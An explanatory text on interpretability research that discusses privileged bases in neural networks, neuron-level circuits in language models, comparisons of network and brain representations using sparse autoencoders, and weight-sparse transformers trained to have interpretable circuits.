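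A system has a privileged basis when its own workings make some axes special. MLP neurons form one because the activation function acts on each of them separately. A neuron in the brain also has its own threshold and sends its own pulses, while a weighted combination of neurons does neither unless another cell computes it. A transformer's residual stream has no built-in privileged basis, because the other parts of the model read from it and write to it through weight matrices that can be changed to compensate for a rotation. Training may still favour some of its axes, since common training methods adjust the step size separately for each weight.

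A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. In toy networks that applied a ReLU to their hidden units, rare features still shared neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of axes matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of components that lets the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". To test a set, they fixed all the other components at their average activations and checked how much of the model's preference for the right form remained. They also fixed only the chosen set, to check whether the preference disappeared.

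Earlier studies had often represented the MLP by its output, the sum it adds to the residual stream. The coordinates of that output have no special status. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, which come just before that sum, they needed sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and sets of SAE latents were no smaller.

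The study weakens one argument for dictionary learning, that neurons are too entangled to give a short account of what a model does. But the neurons in a short account need not all be monosemantic, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement may also matter for many unrelated tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much of this apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that seem polysemantic respond to one thing that researchers have not yet identified.

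Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

For each of the 50 questions, they then multiplied the activation of a single neuron from the group for saying a capital by values from 0, which removes the neuron's activity, to 2, which doubles it. In most cases, some value in this range changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The effect therefore does not depend on reversing the neuron's output or activating it 200 times as strongly as usual. The neuron is a working unit in this task, but it stands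 for a step in the reasoning rather than one familiar thing.

### Axes shared between brains

If the axes in a brain were arbitrary, two people could represent the same things using neurons with quite different preferences. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that popular ways of comparing brains and networks ignore the preferences of individual neurons. These methods compare the geometry of whole populations, much of which stays the same under rotation.

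Khosla and colleagues had asked in a 2024 paper whether this leaves out something important. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) say that paper's result indicates that both networks and brains have privileged axes. Different networks contain neurons with similar preferences, and the brains of different members of a species contain voxels with similar preferences. A voxel is a small block of a brain scan that covers a great many neurons, so similar voxels show that preferences line up at that scale but not that individual neurons match.

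The brain may have neurons selective for faces, places and food because these categories matter to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* questions this explanation because artificial networks also develop such neurons, even though the categories don't matter to them. It hypothesizes instead that privileged axes help a network perform its task when functions like the ReLU act on each unit.

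Axes can be shared across brains and still be hard to interpret. If every brain had a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, the brains could match neuron for neuron, but the direction for cats alone would still involve several neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), David Klindt and colleagues found evidence of such directions in both image networks and recordings from visual cortex, where some combinations of neurons were easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. They see this as consistent with superposition in both kinds of system. But as we saw, features can also lie off the neurons' axes when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

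In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify learns the underlying features up to a linear transformation. Each neuron's activation may therefore be any weighted mixture of the features. The theory does not determine how features line up with neurons, so any similarity between individual neurons in different systems would need a further explanation, such as the effect of the activation function.

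Two codes can predict brain activity about equally well even when only one has axes that mean something to a person. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues built two sets of word vectors, one with a standard method and one with a sparse code, and found that both predicted brain scans about equally well. But in a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 46% for the standard vectors and 92% for the sparse ones.

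### Matching a network to a brain after dictionary learning

Longon and colleagues asked whether superposition can hide similarities between systems. Two networks might represent the same uncorrelated features, one with a single feature per neuron and the other with three features mixed equally in each neuron. The correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other would then be at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the networks would look quite different.

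Researchers first trained pairs of small networks on 64 known features, starting each network from different random connections. The two networks in a pair often stored the same features but arranged them differently across their neurons. Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of neurons sharply improved the match between networks with 16 or 32 neurons. The match worsened for networks with eight neurons, perhaps because the two had stored different features.

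Full-sized image networks gave a similar but less consistent result. SAEs improved the match between two vision transformers at both depths tested. In ResNet50, an older type of image network, they improved the match in a late layer but worsened it in a middle layer.

The comparison with brains used scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. The researchers predicted each voxel's response in the higher visual areas as a weighted sum of a network's activations. In the one person whose figures they report, replacing the network's neurons with SAE latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

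A weighted sum can already undo any rotation of the neurons, so the SAE must have contributed more than new axes. Its encoder switches off latents with low totals, which can separate features that no weighted sum could, as the ReLU did in the earlier triangle. We would therefore expect this improvement if the image networks use superposition. But the latents may also have helped in another way, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may have constructed new representations.

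They applied dictionary learning only to the networks because they had too little brain data to train reliable SAEs. Their result suggests that networks and brains share more features than comparing neurons would show, but it does not show how a brain arranges those features across its neurons. They say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

### Training a network to use single neurons

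Researchers can train a network so that its own units are easier to interpret, instead of finding better axes in a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

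This makes the axes special even in the residual stream. A neuron that reads from a single coordinate might have weights (1, 0), which need one connection. A 45-degree rotation changes them to (0.71, 0.71), which need two. Limiting the number of connections therefore discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates or neurons.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could perform it. On average, these sets needed about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding sets in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Fixing every other component at its average value left performance on the task intact, while fixing only the chosen components severely damaged it.

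The quotation-mark task needed only nine connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. Both neurons are working units with clear roles, though the second represents both types of mark rather than being dedicated to one.

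A second task was to close either a simple list or a nested one. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates nesting. If this account is right, long lists should dilute the average and cause mistakes. They did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Here the strength of one coordinate's activation encodes the list's depth, so recording only whether the unit is on or off would lose part of its meaning.

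Only some units were monosemantic across all the training text. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the connections that remain in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

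These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a leading model. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, translating between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The ordinary model can therefore use the same distinction without a dedicated neuron.
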